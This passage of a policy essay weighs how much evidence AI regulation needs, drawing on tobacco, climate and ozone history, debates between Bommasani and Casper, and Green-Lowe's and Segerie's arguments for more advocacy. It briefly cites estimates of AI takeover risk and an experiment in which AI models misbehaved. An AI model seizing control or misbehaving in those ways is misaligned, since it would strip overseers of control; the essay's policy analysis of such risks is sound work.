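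The evidence on smoking was strong by 1965, so the doctor was asking for what Congress already had. The climate evidence in 1990, by contrast, was incomplete, and the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on climate until 1995. Singer was wrong to treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and each year of emissions made the problem harder to reverse.

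As a policy problem, AI-made sexual images resemble tobacco, because people are already being harmed and another survey wouldn't change whether to protect them. The possible loss of control over AI is closer to climate change in 1990, except that climate scientists had a well-tested theory of why the planet should warm, and there is no equally well-tested theory of why people would lose control of AI.

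Governments handled the ozone layer better. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and while its cause was still disputed, they agreed to halve production of the main chemicals suspected of damaging the layer. In 1990, with better evidence, they agreed to phase the chemicals out. This resembles the third row of the table, except that the new evidence led them to tighten the rule instead of repealing it.

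### Where the two sides agree

Bommasani and 16 co-authors set out the case for a higher standard of evidence in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that if a policy commits a government heavily, the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed four milestones:

1. A classification of the ways AI could cause harm.
2. Research on the marginal risk of each, meaning how much AI adds to dangers that exist without it.
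3. A classification of possible policies.
4. A blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society.

Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to guide anyone, because nobody could say when researchers had reached them. For example, a large database of AI risks that arguably met the first milestone already existed when the article appeared. They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. This was a failure of disclosure, although it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

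The two groups agree more than this exchange suggests. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a look at transparency requirements. A later version, which Bommasani and 19 co-authors published in *Science* in 2025, argues that policy should use evidence and also speed up its production. Casper and Bommasani both later helped write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

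Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule, which makes the agreement easier to see. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

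They list 15 such goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and the United States only one.

Rules of this kind can also reduce risk directly. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a faulty design may later help someone sue. If the law makes a company record dangers anyway, it can't protect itself by keeping quiet, so it has more reason to fix them. Casper and colleagues' proposals would also let courts compare a company's records with its competitors'. These benefits depend on somebody reading the records, so the EU weakens its rules by letting the AI Office keep the full results to itself.

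*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could burden research and favour large companies, which can more easily afford the paperwork. The objection is strongest against requiring approval before release, which isn't among the 15 goals. It is weaker against California's SB 53 because that law applies in full only to the largest developers.

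The history of that California law fits the agreement well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". An expert group he set up, led by three of the *Science* article's authors, then recommended more transparency. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements.

### Three researchers for every advocate

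Some campaigners think that research on AI policy has gone far enough and now takes people away from persuading governments. They often cite a figure from Jason Green-Lowe's *We're Not Advertising Enough*, a forum post of 22 May 2025 that he signed "Mass Driver". Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on catastrophic risks. The post is the third of seven in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series that opens with a request for donations to the centre, which later closed for lack of money.

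He counted 202.5 full-time equivalents doing research on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 doing advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by their job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, counting researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research and government relations and communications staff as advocacy. He split managers between the two and divided support staff according to what their organisation mostly did.

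He left out government employees, most professors, everyone in technical safety, and people who work on recruitment or fundraising. He also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff and his own centre's 10. Adding the centre's staff as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1, and adding only Epoch's staff as researchers raises it to 4.0. He didn't publish the names, for privacy, so readers can't check how he classified people. McAleese's worldwide count gives a ratio of only 2.0. Researchers outnumber advocates in both counts.

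Neither count shows how much of the research is risk analysis. Green-Lowe's figures count policy analysts who draft bills for Congress as researchers, along with people who write more abstract studies. He thinks advocates need such drafts and that 10–20% of the field should write them. He objects to the more abstract work, such as a 73-page study by the think tank RAND of whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommends further research.

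Green-Lowe says the case for more advocates is mostly arithmetic. If 1,000 builders have a year to cover a large site with houses, one of them should work full time as a surveyor, because a better layout helps all the others. If there are only two builders, both are needed to build houses. Likewise, he argues, a paper that makes advocates slightly more effective does little good when there are fewer than 60 advocates.

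The comparison with surveying a building site is inexact because governments everywhere can use the same study for years, while a survey helps with only one site. Builders also know they want houses, but governments can't be as sure they want a new law, since it may backfire.

Readers raised several objections. One thought that researchers still lacked good enough answers. Another pointed out that good research builds credibility, and that Yoshua Bengio has more influence than many full-time advocates combined. Green-Lowe replied that the first famous scientist to support a policy is transformative and the tenth is "mostly just a statistic".

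A reader of the next post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, argued that few people have the talent for both research and advocacy, so people would not switch jobs just because the funding moved. He had technical researchers in mind and withdrew the objection when he learned that Green-Lowe was writing only about governance. But the objection seems to apply to governance too, since Green-Lowe describes good advocates as extroverts and researchers as people who like to sit alone and write.

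Another commenter on that post gave an example of advocacy backfiring. Campaigners had worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order on AI, and he thought this had turned Republicans against a subject they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe agreed that the order had been a mistake, but concluded that campaigners should find supporters in both parties before they act.

Advocates also have as much trouble as strategists showing what they have achieved. The centre held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got its changes into three draft bills, but a former employee who defends its work wrote that nobody really knows what difference it made.

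### Whether enough is already known

Green-Lowe argues against waiting because nobody needs to know when superintelligence will arrive to see that "the correct level of regulation today is not zero". He would require the head of an AI company to consult someone else, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. That demand is modest, and the evidence for it is reasonable. But he goes too far in claiming that any of a wide range of rules would be better than none. He also relies on the mathematical result about power-seeking that Thorstad thinks proves too little.

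A more recent version of the argument depends less on theory. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) writes that companies and governments aren't using the measures they already know about. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He cites a rating of risk management by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59%. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points by copying others, without any new research, but would still be 41 points short of a full score.

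Segerie also uses an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's conditions and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to 19%, so the agreement would remove 58% of the risk instead of 84%. These figures are one person's guesses, but the revision supports Segerie's argument in one respect, because a government that wanted an agreement that cut the risk to 7% would presumably still want one that cut it to 19%.

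He thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a disaster to persuade people. An accident leads to new rules only if officials already understand what it means and somebody has proposals ready. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, for example, the US regulator could turn to a study it had neglected for almost four years. Such preparation takes analysis as well as advocacy.

In practice Segerie relies on research a good deal. He shows officials an experiment in which AI models misbehaved, and calls it the best demonstration he knows of. Readers corrected some of his evidence. He had searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used a language model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie added the correction but maintained that fewer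 than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

He wants at least as many advocates as researchers in American AI governance, and perhaps three times as many. Neither he nor Green-Lowe has evidence for a particular ratio. Their case is stronger for the narrower claim that research shouldn't delay measures whose value is already clear.

### A test for useful analysis

A legislator who hears that a decision needs more research can ask for three things in writing before the research begins:

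1. The decision that it will inform.
2. The result that would change that decision.
3. The date by which the result is due.

If the date passes without a result, she decides on the evidence she has. In the passages that Casper and colleagues quote, neither the doctor in 1965 nor Singer in 1990 said how much evidence would be enough or when to expect it. Bommasani's blueprint would match policies to circumstances in advance, but it sets no date.

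The test is meant for research offered as a reason to wait. It would wrongly rule out a search for unidentified dangers, because nobody can name the results beforehand. But such a search is not a reason to postpone a decision either.

DNA screening, a measure in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, shows how the test works. Screening means that a company making DNA to order checks each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it. Segerie calls this a low-cost measure that people have recommended for years, and it was still not mandatory in mid-2026.

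Suppose a senator proposes waiting for a larger study of how much AI helps beginners make a virus before deciding whether to require screening. It is hard to name a result that would change the decision. Screening also stops people who don't use AI, so it would be worth having even if the study found that AI gave no help at all, and waiting would only delay it.

A different study could pass. Researchers could send DNA suppliers disguised orders for harmless fragments of dangerous sequences and count how many orders are shipped. The senator could agree in advance that if suppliers who already screen orders ship more than 5% of these (an invented figure), the law should set a standard of accuracy for screening instead of only requiring it. The results would be due before the committee votes, and without them the bill would go ahead with only the screening requirement.

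The study of beginners could still help an AI company decide whether to remove its filter against questions about viruses. The company could promise to keep the filter if beginners who use the unfiltered model succeed noticeably more often than beginners with only the internet. The filter would stay on until the results came in, so waiting would make nobody less safe.
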